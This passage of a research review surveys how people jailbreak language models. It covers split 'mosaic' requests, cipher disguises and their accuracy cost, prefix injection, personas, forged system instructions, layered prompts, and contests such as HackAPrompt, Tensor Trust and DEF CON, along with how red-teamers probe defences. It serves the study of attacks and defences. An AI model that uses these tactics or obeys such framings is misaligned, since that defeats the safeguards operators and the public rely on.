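Glukhov and colleagues describe a harder case called mosaic prompts. The attacker asks for each piece in a separate chat and puts the answers together without the model's help. Someone trying to copy a bakery's secret cake could ask about the flour in one chat, the oven in another and the icing in a third. No single exchange contains the recipe, so a classifier that checks whole exchanges can't detect it. The attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, but the model may be able to help with that too. Glukhov and colleagues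 suggest that developers treat this as a computer security problem, and monitor users and control access as well as filter text.

### What a disguise costs

A model that has to decode a question, work out the answer and write it in another code makes more mistakes than one that answers directly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a test of two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of which split up the request and disguised the answer. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude got 74.2% right without a disguise, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of Claude's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

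Anthropic did not find this very reassuring. The gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that some disguises have much smaller drawbacks than others, so attackers may find ones with even smaller drawbacks. Neither attack used a disguise tailored to the specific request, so the figures are also weak evidence about the drawbacks of code words and metaphors.

Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax. They define it as the share of the original model's accuracy that disappears after a successful jailbreak:

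jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a jailbreak cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. The calculation leaves out questions the model still refuses, so an attack can have both a low success rate and a low tax. Applying the formula to Anthropic's figures gives a tax of 56% for one attack and 34% for the other.

It is hard to measure how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers to real harmful requests, because only an expert can judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, and then tried to jailbreak them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They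 also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that the strange wording wasn't causing the errors. The jailbreaks still reduced Claude's accuracy by up to 26%.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between the eight attacks. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, cut one Llama model's accuracy on school maths by 91%, from 93.9% to roughly 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy very little. MultiJail, the translation attack, cut the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems by more than 40%. Attacks that got past the refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

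### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models didn't keep more of their accuracy when jailbroken. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model generally lost about as much as the 8-billion and 70-billion versions. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic got the opposite result with Claude models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless biology and science questions, tried ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak, and kept the best score. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible before answering.

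The table gives results for two of the five question sets. CloningScenarios is about planning laboratory procedures that copy pieces of DNA. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | GPQA Diamond: normal | GPQA Diamond: jailbroken | Share lost | CloningScenarios: normal | CloningScenarios: jailbroken | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% |
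| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 27% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

On GPQA Diamond, the accuracy loss shrinks steadily as the models improve, but on CloningScenarios it rises again for the strongest setting, because thinking raised the normal score much more than the jailbroken one. CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average loss across the five question sets, and the average for the other four is about 3.5%. Its questions are long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to each. Across all five sets, jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more.

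Stronger models seem to lose less performance mainly because they are better at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and the more capable models lost almost no performance with simple ones such as Morse code. This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from size, since most of their attacks rephrased the question or surrounded it with other text, which doesn't require decoding. They also tested a different family of models from an earlier generation. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the evidence that stronger models lose less is best for ciphers.

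Better decoding also creates a problem for classifiers. Anthropic has built several of its classifiers from Haiku models and used them to guard Opus 4. If a large model can read ciphers that a small one cannot, the classifier may fall further behind each time the guarded model improves. Probes might help, because they can draw on the guarded model's own understanding of the text. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), probes on an open model still detected malicious prompts when the model shifted every letter of its answer by three places. But the probes checked the prompt before the model answered, and only the answer was in cipher, so the test doesn't show how well they would recognise a disguised request.

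Disguises would probably reduce a model's performance more for a criminal than they did on the question sets. There, the model's final answer was just the letter of an option, whereas someone who wanted long instructions would need all of them in code. Zhu and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain language, which a monitor could easily have read. The researchers then prompted it to use the cipher throughout. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, the agent lost 40% of its score on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets. Even then it often slipped back into plain language, so how much a complete disguise would reduce its score remains unknown.

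An attacker can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by leaving the question readable. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, searches for a string of text that misleads the classifier when placed in front of an ordinary question. In the test with 25 biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. A few elaborate ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced accuracy by about a third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

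## Personas, false framings and layered prompts

An attacker can also leave a request readable, rather than encoding it in a cipher, and change how the model interprets the situation. Someone who wants the murderer's name from the crime-novel chatbot might claim to be the book's editor, ask the chatbot to play a gossiping butler, or tell it to begin its reply with "The murderer is". Each tactic adds a reason to answer that competes with the reason to refuse.

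### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that an attacker can make these aims conflict by writing a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or producing improbable text. They call this "competing objectives". It differs from mismatched generalization, the weakness that ciphers exploit, because the safety training may cover the request and still be overridden by the other aims.

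Wei and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve the problem. OpenAI's method for training InstructGPT, which GPT-4 builds on, penalises the model for moving too far from its original text predictions, even while teaching it to be safe. A model of any size therefore still has some tendency to produce the likely continuation rather than the safe one.

### Demands on the form of the answer

A model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If a chatbot has written "The murderer is", an apology would be a strange way to finish the sentence. Attackers exploit this by asking the model to begin its reply with particular words, a tactic Wei and colleagues call prefix injection. The request is harmless in itself, so the model's training favours obeying it, and the opening then makes a refusal unlikely. An attacker can also forbid the stock phrases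 that refusals tend to contain, or allow only short words, which rules out the formal style that refusals usually have.

Wei and colleagues tried these demands on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from developers' own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered one request without any attack, seven when told to begin with an enthusiastic opening, and only two when that opening was changed to "Hello!". It answered eight when told not to use refusal phrases, and none when the rules were reversed to encourage apologies. The content of the demand mattered, though the numbers are small. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted the enthusiastic opening every time.

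Schulhoff and colleagues object that "competing objectives" may be too broad to be useful, since almost any successful prompt injection could count as an example. The "Hello!" and reversed-rules tests partly address this objection, because the theory correctly predicted that those versions would do worse. But Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' training, so their evidence for the theory is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the theory a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are not sufficiently understood.

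An attacker can make a refusal part of the requested output. In one jailbreak that Wei and colleagues describe, the attacker asks the model to lecture on OpenAI's content rules, then write a line announcing that the lecture is over and the tone will change. The model can then state its objections and still answer the request.

### Characters and fiction

Chatbots ordinarily play characters on request. If one agrees to play a butler who can't keep a secret, it has to either break character or reveal who the murderer is. Fiction creates a similar conflict, because the forbidden content is now part of a story the user has asked for. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting concealed jailbreaks, illustrates this with a harmless request for advice on how to stop people pirating one's work. In one version, the user wants the advice for a film script about a character who protects his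 creations. In another, scriptwriters need a convincing forum post for a documentary drama. The useful content would be much the same in both.

Novelists and scriptwriters make such requests honestly, so a developer who trained a model to refuse all of them would lose legitimate users. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that came with a purely role-play prompt, but with those prompts it also refused a harmless request included as a check.

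Like escalation, the framing doesn't hide the answer from an output filter. The filter can still block "It was Mabel" when a character in a story says it.

Characters may also work because a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker before its developer trains it to play one, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and recorded the models' internal states. In these states, the roles differed mainly along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to assistant-like ones, such as consultants and reviewers. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state slightly away from the assistant end, the model took on other identities more fully. Pushing the state along this line also changed how often persona jailbreaks succeeded.

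On this account, a persona works mainly by moving the model away from the character that learned to refuse, rather than by outweighing its training to refuse. Both could happen at once. Lu and colleagues also found that keeping the model's internal state within its normal range along this line reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. This possible defence requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has and an outside attacker usually does not.

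### Claimed authority and false system instructions

Suppose a reader tells the chatbot that she is the book's editor and needs the murderer's name within ten minutes, before the cover goes to print. The chatbot can't check this, and refusing would be unhelpful if she is telling the truth. The deadline makes refusing seem worse and leaves no time to ask for proof. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives milder examples, such as saying that a request is "for research", which strengthen the model's tendency to help and so weaken the safety constraint. Honest researchers also say this. A developer who wants to give some users more trust can verify their identities outside the conversation, where it is harder to make a false claim.

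Some attackers imitate the chatbot's operator, who gives it standing instructions in a system prompt that the model reads before the conversation begins. Wei and colleagues tried a public role-play jailbreak called Evil Confidant on GPT-4. It got answers to 17 of 32 requests when they put it in the system prompt, but to none when they put it in the user's message. Ordinary chatbot users can't edit the system prompt, so an attacker may write a message that looks like one.

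The disguise can work because models are poor at distinguishing who wrote what. Developers label each part of the text as coming from the operator, the user or an outside tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage, and found that this depends more on how the text sounds than on its label. They then inserted passages that imitated the model's own private reasoning. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, but almost never without the forged reasoning. The more strongly a model's internal state confused the roles, the more likely the attack was to succeed, and the researchers could measure this confusion before the model began its response. The same confusion helps instructions hidden in web pages hijack agents.

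In terms of competing objectives, a forged instruction sets the model's obedience to its operator against its training to refuse. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that stricter rules about whom to obey will not be enough if the model misidentifies the speaker.

### Why layers help

Each layer of a prompt can deal with a different obstacle. Suppose the crime-novel chatbot has refusal training and an output filter that blocks Mabel's name. Asking the chatbot to play the butler gets past the refusal training, but the filter catches "Mabel". Using flower names for the suspects would get past the filter, but the chatbot would still refuse to identify the murderer. When the two tactics are combined, the butler identifies Mabel by her code name, "the tulip". Telling him to start with "It was the" makes a last-minute refusal less likely.

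Layering techniques can also help an attacker against a model with no separate filter. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is too unlike anything in its safety training. Training on every combination is impractical because ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, before counting different wordings.

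Wei and colleagues measured the effect by building up a prompt in stages. The table shows how many of the 32 requests each model answered, converted from the paper's published percentages.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for a particular opening | 7 | 0 |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 8 | 5 |
| Base64 encoding | 11 | 12 |
| All three together | 18 | 21 |
| The three plus a demand on style | 22 | 27 |
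| Those four plus a website format and other formatting rules | 30 | 26 |

The Claude column gives better evidence for layering than the GPT-4 column. On their own, the first three attacks could have broken at most 17 different Claude requests (0 + 5 + 12), but the combination broke 21, so it broke at least four that none of the three broke alone. On GPT-4, the three separate attacks could have broken up to 26 requests in total, so trying them one after another might have worked as well as combining them. The combination still has an advantage in a contest that allows only one prompt.

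### Why long stacks become brittle

Each layer also gives the model another instruction to follow. If a model followed each of six layers correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would follow all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Weak models fail sooner, and the combined prompts did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow such complicated instructions. A simple role-play template called AIM, however, got it to answer 31 of the 32 requests. On Claude, the last set of additions in the table reduced the number of answers from 27 to 26.

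A long stack also gives the developer more places to interrupt the attack. If the attack needs every layer, blocking any one of them stops it, and each layer may contain something a classifier can recognise. Decoding and formatting can also make the answer worse, as the cipher tests showed. An extra layer is therefore worth adding only if it overcomes an obstacle that the others don't. Some of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected use only one strategy.

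### HackAPrompt

The early open contests show what large numbers of people tried when these tactics were new. In HackAPrompt, which ran in May and June 2023, entrants from more than 50 countries wrote over 600,000 prompts. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL, a smaller open model. Each challenge inserted their text into a ready-made prompt for a task such as translating a sentence or suggesting a film title, and they had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" or a hidden key instead. Both outputs are harmless, so the contest mostly tested whether users could override an operator's instructions and provided little evidence about refusal training.

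In the practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those that entrants submitted for a score. The model had to output the exact phrase with nothing after it, but ChatGPT tended to add a full stop or an explanation, so teams spent much of their effort on output format. "Please" was much rarer in successful prompts, so politeness didn't seem to help.

Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques and showed how some contain others. A "context ignoring" attack, for example, combines a simple instruction with an order to disregard earlier ones. They had GPT-4 label 1,000 prompts, and almost all contained more than one instruction. Among the more specific techniques, the paper's text lists context ignoring as the most common, but a chart caption lists "context continuation", which continues the operator's prompt and adds a further instruction. GPT-4's labels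 matched the researchers' own only about 75% of the time, so a close ranking would be uncertain even without this inconsistency.

On the unsolved emoji-only challenge, the winning team got the model to reply with ordinary text, but couldn't control the text well enough to produce the phrase on its own.

### How the scoring favoured short prompts

Schulhoff and colleagues had noticed that successful prompts were often very long, and that some developers were limiting length as a defence. They therefore rewarded brevity, hoping for short and robust attacks. A successful prompt earned

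score = difficulty × (10,000 − number of tokens),

and the score doubled if the prompt worked on ChatGPT, the hardest of the three models. (The paper's formula has 100,000 in place of 10,000, but its worked example and the leaderboard use 10,000.)

The ninth challenge banned the letters of "PWNED" and put a backslash before every character, which made English almost unreadable to the model. The eventual winners found that the model could still read Chinese, but ChatGPT kept adding unwanted text after the target phrase. Their first solution padded the prompt to more than 4,000 tokens, so that the model ran out of room before it could add anything. A 4,000-token prompt was worth 108,000 points. The team then found a way to drop the padding and cut the prompt to about 950 tokens, then 500 and finally 227, which was worth 175,914 points.

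On easy challenges, shorter prompts earned few extra points. The second-placed team scored 19,980 on the first challenge with ten tokens, while a rival scored 19,970 with fifteen. But the leading teams had solved the same challenges, so small differences could affect their ranking. Average prompt length rose when entrants discovered the padding trick and fell towards the deadline as they trimmed their prompts.

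The submitted prompts are therefore a skewed sample of what attackers do. A persona with a back-story takes many words, and the scoring gave entrants a reason to cut every word they could. Trimming didn't make the prompts robust. The second-placed team found that an extra blank line, different quotation marks, or "no period" instead of "no dot" could change the reply. The third-placed team made small changes to each promising prompt and started over if it was too unstable.

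### Tensor Trust

In the online game Tensor Trust, players wrote defences as well as attacks. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated bank where GPT-3.5 Turbo guards each player's account. The owner chooses a secret access code and writes instructions that go before and after whatever a visitor types. The model should reply "access granted" only to the code. An attacker who gets that reply steals some of the owner's money, and a failed attack earns the owner a little. The owner can't simply tell the model to refuse everyone, because the code has to work, just as real products have to work for legitimate users.

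The published data contains 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Some attacks made the model reveal the code, and others got the "access granted" reply without it. Toyer and colleagues used a program to group 3,912 successful attacks by their wording, which gives a rough idea of what worked:

| Strategy | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Ask or order the model directly | 374 |
| Start with the same characters repeated many times | 304 |
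| Dictate how the reply begins, usually with the model's own rejection | 221 |
| Claim that the earlier text was ambiguous or wrong | 193 |
| Change, add to or cancel the instructions | 161 |
| Have the model play a sentient door with a new access code | 109 |
| Ask for a poem, rap or story containing the password | 52 |
| Have the model play another character that reveals the password | 22 |

Most players began by asking directly, then moved to the sentient door, and later to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled strangely. Ideas spread quickly because players could see the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts, and they copied the useful parts into their own attacks. In this way players built layered prompts without anyone having to invent all the parts. One part might cancel the owner's opening instructions while another dictated the reply.

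Toyer and colleagues also tried labelling the owner's text as system instructions and the attacker's as a user message, but this made little difference. That fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that how text sounds affects models more than how it is labelled. Claude's resistance to role-play made it a poor guard. When an owner told it that it was an online security system, it insisted that it was a chatbot called Claude.

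Toyer and colleagues made small changes to three attacks from the game and used them to try to get ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard to joke about Kim Jong Un, which all three chatbots refused to do when asked directly. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

### DAN, God-Mode and other public templates

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the best-known public jailbreak. The user pastes in a long description of a character who follows no rules, tells the model to start its replies with the character's name, and adds a question. The prompt combines a persona with a formatting instruction. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times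 the length of ordinary prompts, and often combined several techniques. Most contributors posted only once, but 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

The five best templates succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Some of the forbidden questions were fairly mild, though. Across the six models tested, jailbreaks worked most easily in the political lobbying and legal opinion categories.

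Developers can also study published templates. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked in fewer than one attempt in ten. But the update seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the method behind them. The most effective templates still succeeded in 47.7% of attempts, and this rose to 77.8% when Shen and colleagues changed 5% of the words and to 85.7% when they changed 10%.

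God-Mode is a later template associated with the jailbreaker known as Pliny. Anthropic names it and DAN as examples of universal jailbreaks, and trains its classifiers partly on artificial examples written in the style of known jailbreaks. Copying a famous template unchanged is therefore unlikely to work against these classifiers. No entrant in Anthropic's 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak.

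Role-play as a technique has lasted better than specific prompts such as DAN and God-Mode. When Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, role-play scenarios, often placed in the system prompt, were among the most successful strategies, along with ciphers, code words and prompt injection. Role-play also appears in the collection that Zhu and colleagues tested on Claude models in 2026. But neither source reports how often an unmodified version of either prompt works against a current model.

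Skilled attackers still use templates. All 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' collection are fixed patterns that a program can insert a new question into, and a universal jailbreak more or less has to be a template.

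## How skilled attackers probe a target and choose a tactic

A template gives an attacker a starting point, but it may fail against a defence that its inventor never faced. The attacker then has to work out from the model's replies which kind of defence is present. Li and colleagues describe in unusual detail how professionals do this, because they asked Scale AI's testers what had and hadn't worked against each defence.

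### Reading a refusal

Suppose the crime-novel chatbot won't name the murderer, and the reader wants to find out what is stopping it. She asks it to describe each family member. It describes four of them at length, but its description of Mabel breaks off after six words. A filter is probably checking the replies for Mabel's name, so asking the chatbot to use a code name for her might work. If the chatbot instead describes Mabel freely but refuses every message containing the word "murderer", rewording the question might be enough. If it refuses every wording, the model itself has probably learned to recognise the request, and the reader would need to give it a reason to answer, such as a role to play.

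Scale AI's testers attacked four defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model. The defences behaved differently under attack, which gave the testers clues about how to get past them.

| Defence | How it works | What testers noticed | What some testers found useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Circuit breakers | Certain words turned the reply, and everything after it, into gibberish | New names for forbidden things, innocent-looking questions |
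| CYGNET | Gray Swan's closed-source model, also with circuit breakers | Replies "short-circuited", but the chat could continue | Disguised text, reversal tricks, direct requests |
| LAT | Training that disturbs the model's internal state so that it learns to stay safe | Replies broke off, and further refusals followed | Fiction, acting naive |
| DERTA | Training to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start | Ordinary refusals, which testers could often overcome | Reversal tricks, asking directly, asking again |

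RR's triggers were the easiest to find. One tester asked it what various ordinary words meant, noted which ones produced gibberish, and started again with made-up names for those things. Even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. The testers thought this sensitivity would drive legitimate users away, but they also learned from it which words to avoid.

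Attackers can rehearse on a model whose instructions they know. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them as a hobby. One interviewee wrote a system prompt containing a secret answer and an order never to reveal it, then tried to extract the answer. Because he knew the secret, he could tell whether the model had revealed it or made something up.

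### Restarting and branching

A refusal stays in the conversation, and the model processes it again before every later reply. With RR, a single garbled answer spoiled the rest of the chat, so testers branched off from an earlier message or opened a new chat. Testers could more easily continue the same chat with DERTA, although one had to keep repeating that the harmful activity was part of a game.

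One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees compared the problem to a model that has put werewolves into a story. Asking the model to forget them doesn't work, so the writer has to undo messages until the werewolves are gone. But restarting also throws away any useful context the attacker has built up.

A tester who attacked LAT suspected that the model still had access to messages deleted by branching. The tester therefore asked about harmless subjects, such as sheep in New Zealand, between attempts, but didn't know whether this helped. If the interface did remove the old messages, these questions can't have made much difference.

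Restarting also lets an attacker retry the same wording, which may work because models' replies are partly random. Scale AI's testers could choose among three temperature settings, which control this randomness. Even so, most attempts fail. Gray Swan (2025) reports that entrants in the 2025 agent contest succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%.

Attackers reuse what works. One CYGNET tester found a way of styling the input that worked so well that the tester used it in many submissions, often combined with other tactics. Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them, so such discoveries may not last. Most of the people they interviewed had no organised system for recording prompts and results, and many thought they should have one.

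### Scale AI's seven tactics

Scale AI developed a list of seven tactics over dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. Researchers still use the list, for example in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (September 2026).

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Example with the crime-novel chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for the forbidden content outright | "Who is the murderer?" |
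| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a statement | "Mabel did it, didn't she? Tell me more." |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | Builds up to the request through harmless-looking messages | Asks about plots, then the family, then alibis |
| Injection | Supplies text or instructions meant to produce a particular reply | Dictates a sentence that the reply must include |
| Obfuscation | Disguises or buries the request | Gives the suspects flower names |
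| Output format | Asks for a particular format or style | Wants a theatre programme describing each character's part in the plot |
| Request framing | Puts the request in a fictional, urgent or emotional setting | Claims to be the editor, with a deadline |

"Injection" here is different from prompt injection. The seven categories overlap. A conversation might combine flower names with a false deadline, but the tester had to pick one dominant tactic for each success.

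Li and colleagues counted these dominant tactics for each defence:

| Defence | Direct request | Obfuscation | Hidden Intention Streamline | Other four tactics | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 40 (32%) | 28 (23%) | 32 (26%) | 24 (19%) | 124 |
| LAT | 26 (14%) | 60 (33%) | 41 (23%) | 54 (30%) | 181 |
| DERTA | 111 (53%) | 32 (15%) | 28 (13%) | 40 (19%) | 211 |
| CYGNET | 51 (30%) | 44 (26%) | 48 (28%) | 26 (15%) | 169 |

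Professionals often succeeded with direct requests, but most of these probably involved some persistence or rewording, since more than nine in ten of their successful attacks took more than one message. The counts also leave out failures. If testers usually began with a direct request, that tactic would be credited with all the easy cases, even if it worked less often than the others.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a jailbreaking challenge with nine tasks and includes failed attempts. Encoding and obfuscation succeeded in only 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), while DAN-style prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 (32%). Putting the request in a harmless-seeming context was the only technique that contributed to at least one success on every task. Most conversations combined several techniques, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

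A benchmark's mix of tactics can differ greatly from the mix that skilled attackers use. *MultiBreak*, which uses many of Scale AI's labels as examples of its own categories, contains 5,796 conversations based on escalation but only 34 based on obfuscation. In Scale AI's tests, obfuscation accounted for 164 of 685 successes, slightly more than escalation. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark without being tested much against a tactic that skilled attackers use often.

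### The same trick on different defences

The testers' survey answers show how they changed tactics between defences. One favourite was "Opposite Day", which tells the model that everything is reversed and it should respond in the opposite way from usual. One tester called this the "workhorse" against DERTA, and others found it useful against CYGNET. A tester who had relied on it against CYGNET found LAT almost immune to it, but asking LAT for a particular tone of voice worked.

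Testers found that fiction, another standard tactic, worked poorly against RR and against RMU, a fifth defence, which tries to make a model forget hazardous biology. Renaming the forbidden concepts worked better against both.

But the testers didn't always agree. One got good results against LAT by setting the conversation on a "Bizarro Earth" where everything was reversed, which sounds similar to Opposite Day. Another disagreement concerned RR: one tester called direct requests "pretty much unusable" against it, yet they were the most common dominant tactic in successful attacks on it. The survey was optional and only a handful of people answered for each defence, so the answers are better evidence of how testers adapted than of which tactic works best. The disagreements may also mean that wording and timing matter as much as the choice of tactic.

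### How long a successful attack takes

Scale AI's testers had a 30-minute limit, and their successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. Defenses with lower success rates did not always take longer to break. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against RR, the lowest rate, and 75.4% against LAT, but their successful attacks on RR were faster on average.

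This is probably because the averages cover only successful attacks. A defense can stop more attackers than another and still have a shorter average time to break, if the attackers who succeed do so quickly. RR may be somewhat like this, because a tester who found its trigger words could get past them quickly.

Testers can also misjudge difficulty. One tester estimated that breaking CYGNET took 10 to 15 minutes longer than breaking DERTA, but the average times differed by only about four minutes.

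In the biology test of RMU, testers could spend as long as they liked on each question. A successful attack took 20.5 minutes on average, but the testers worked for 240 hours altogether and broke only 22 of the 43 questions, or about 11 hours of work for each question broken. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need specialist knowledge to recover highly technical information.

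### Motives and intuition

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

Most interviewees said they attacked models out of curiosity or for fun. One described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Some were worried about the technology and wanted to show that AI companies did not have it under control. Others hoped to find work, or enjoyed the attention a good screenshot attracted. All denied malicious intent, though people with criminal aims would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview. The study also predates most of the large cash contests, which may attract people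 with other motives.

The hobbyists typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and rarely planned it. One relied on "snap judgments" about which techniques would work. Another said the techniques were more like a pile of unlabelled powders and potions than a toolbox, because people know what a tool does before they use it.

Inie and colleagues nevertheless found enough regularity to sort the techniques into 12 strategies. A few interviewees were more systematic. One made a grid with attack methods along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, then tested the combinations. This is slower than following a hunch, but it can reveal weaknesses nobody would have guessed.

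### Beginners at DEF CON

In August 2023, the Generative Red Team Challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON 31 had 2,244 participants. They tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports. The participants included 220 students whom one of the organisers had flown in. Each person had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

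Participants had enough time to send about 74 messages each but submitted only 2,702 attempts for judging, about 1.2 per person. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. The chatbots were much harder to trick into breaking their own rules.

These results reflect the models' errors more than the participants' skill at jailbreaking. In 2023 a chatbot could get a sum wrong without any attack, and developers do not train models to refuse arithmetic. The percentages also cover only attempts that participants thought worth submitting. The models varied too, since some companies provided research versions with little safety training and others added extra layers of protection.

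The best strategies looked much like ordinary use, according to the organisers' report quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants asked for a story or a role-play, or spoke as if they were experts, and the model tended to agree with them even when they were wrong. A beginner can therefore use an effective tactic without realising it.

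The next year's event required a different kind of skill. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the event as more procedural and less focused on one-off prompts. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested an open model called OLMo and earned cash by demonstrating flaws that its developers needed to disclose in the model's documentation.

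### What skill consists of

Attacking chatbots does not seem to require technical training. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Scale AI's testers all had degrees, but only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. Most had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released.

Inie and colleagues also summarise a study by Yu and colleagues, who asked 92 people from different backgrounds to try jailbreaking. People with no special training could do it, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaks more highly tended to succeed more often, which suggests that familiarity with jailbreaks helps.

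Part of the skill is knowing where to probe, including which language to use. In a contest run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, one successful attempt to extract a secret in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the model revealed the secret immediately in reply to a simple question, according to the agency's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026).

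Participants differ in ability. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players in which about 98% of active players completed the introductory task but only 34% completed the final one, which had several steps. That 34% is still a large group, so the result doesn't show that success depends on a few exceptional players. It also doesn't show how successes were distributed in contests with much harder targets. Leaderboards can exaggerate differences in skill, because people who spend far more hours on a contest usually find more jailbreaks.

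Attackers can also get help from language models, including the target itself. One of Scale AI's testers had a model such as ChatGPT write fake scholarly articles, then gave them to CYGNET to persuade it that harmful ideas were harmless or that false ones were true. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed asked the target how they should have worded a request. This help can save an attacker a lot of writing, but the attacker still has to judge whether the target's answer is any good. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) includes the continued need for human judgement among its eight lessons, along with the use of automation to cover more risks.

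### Whether the pool of attackers is shrinking

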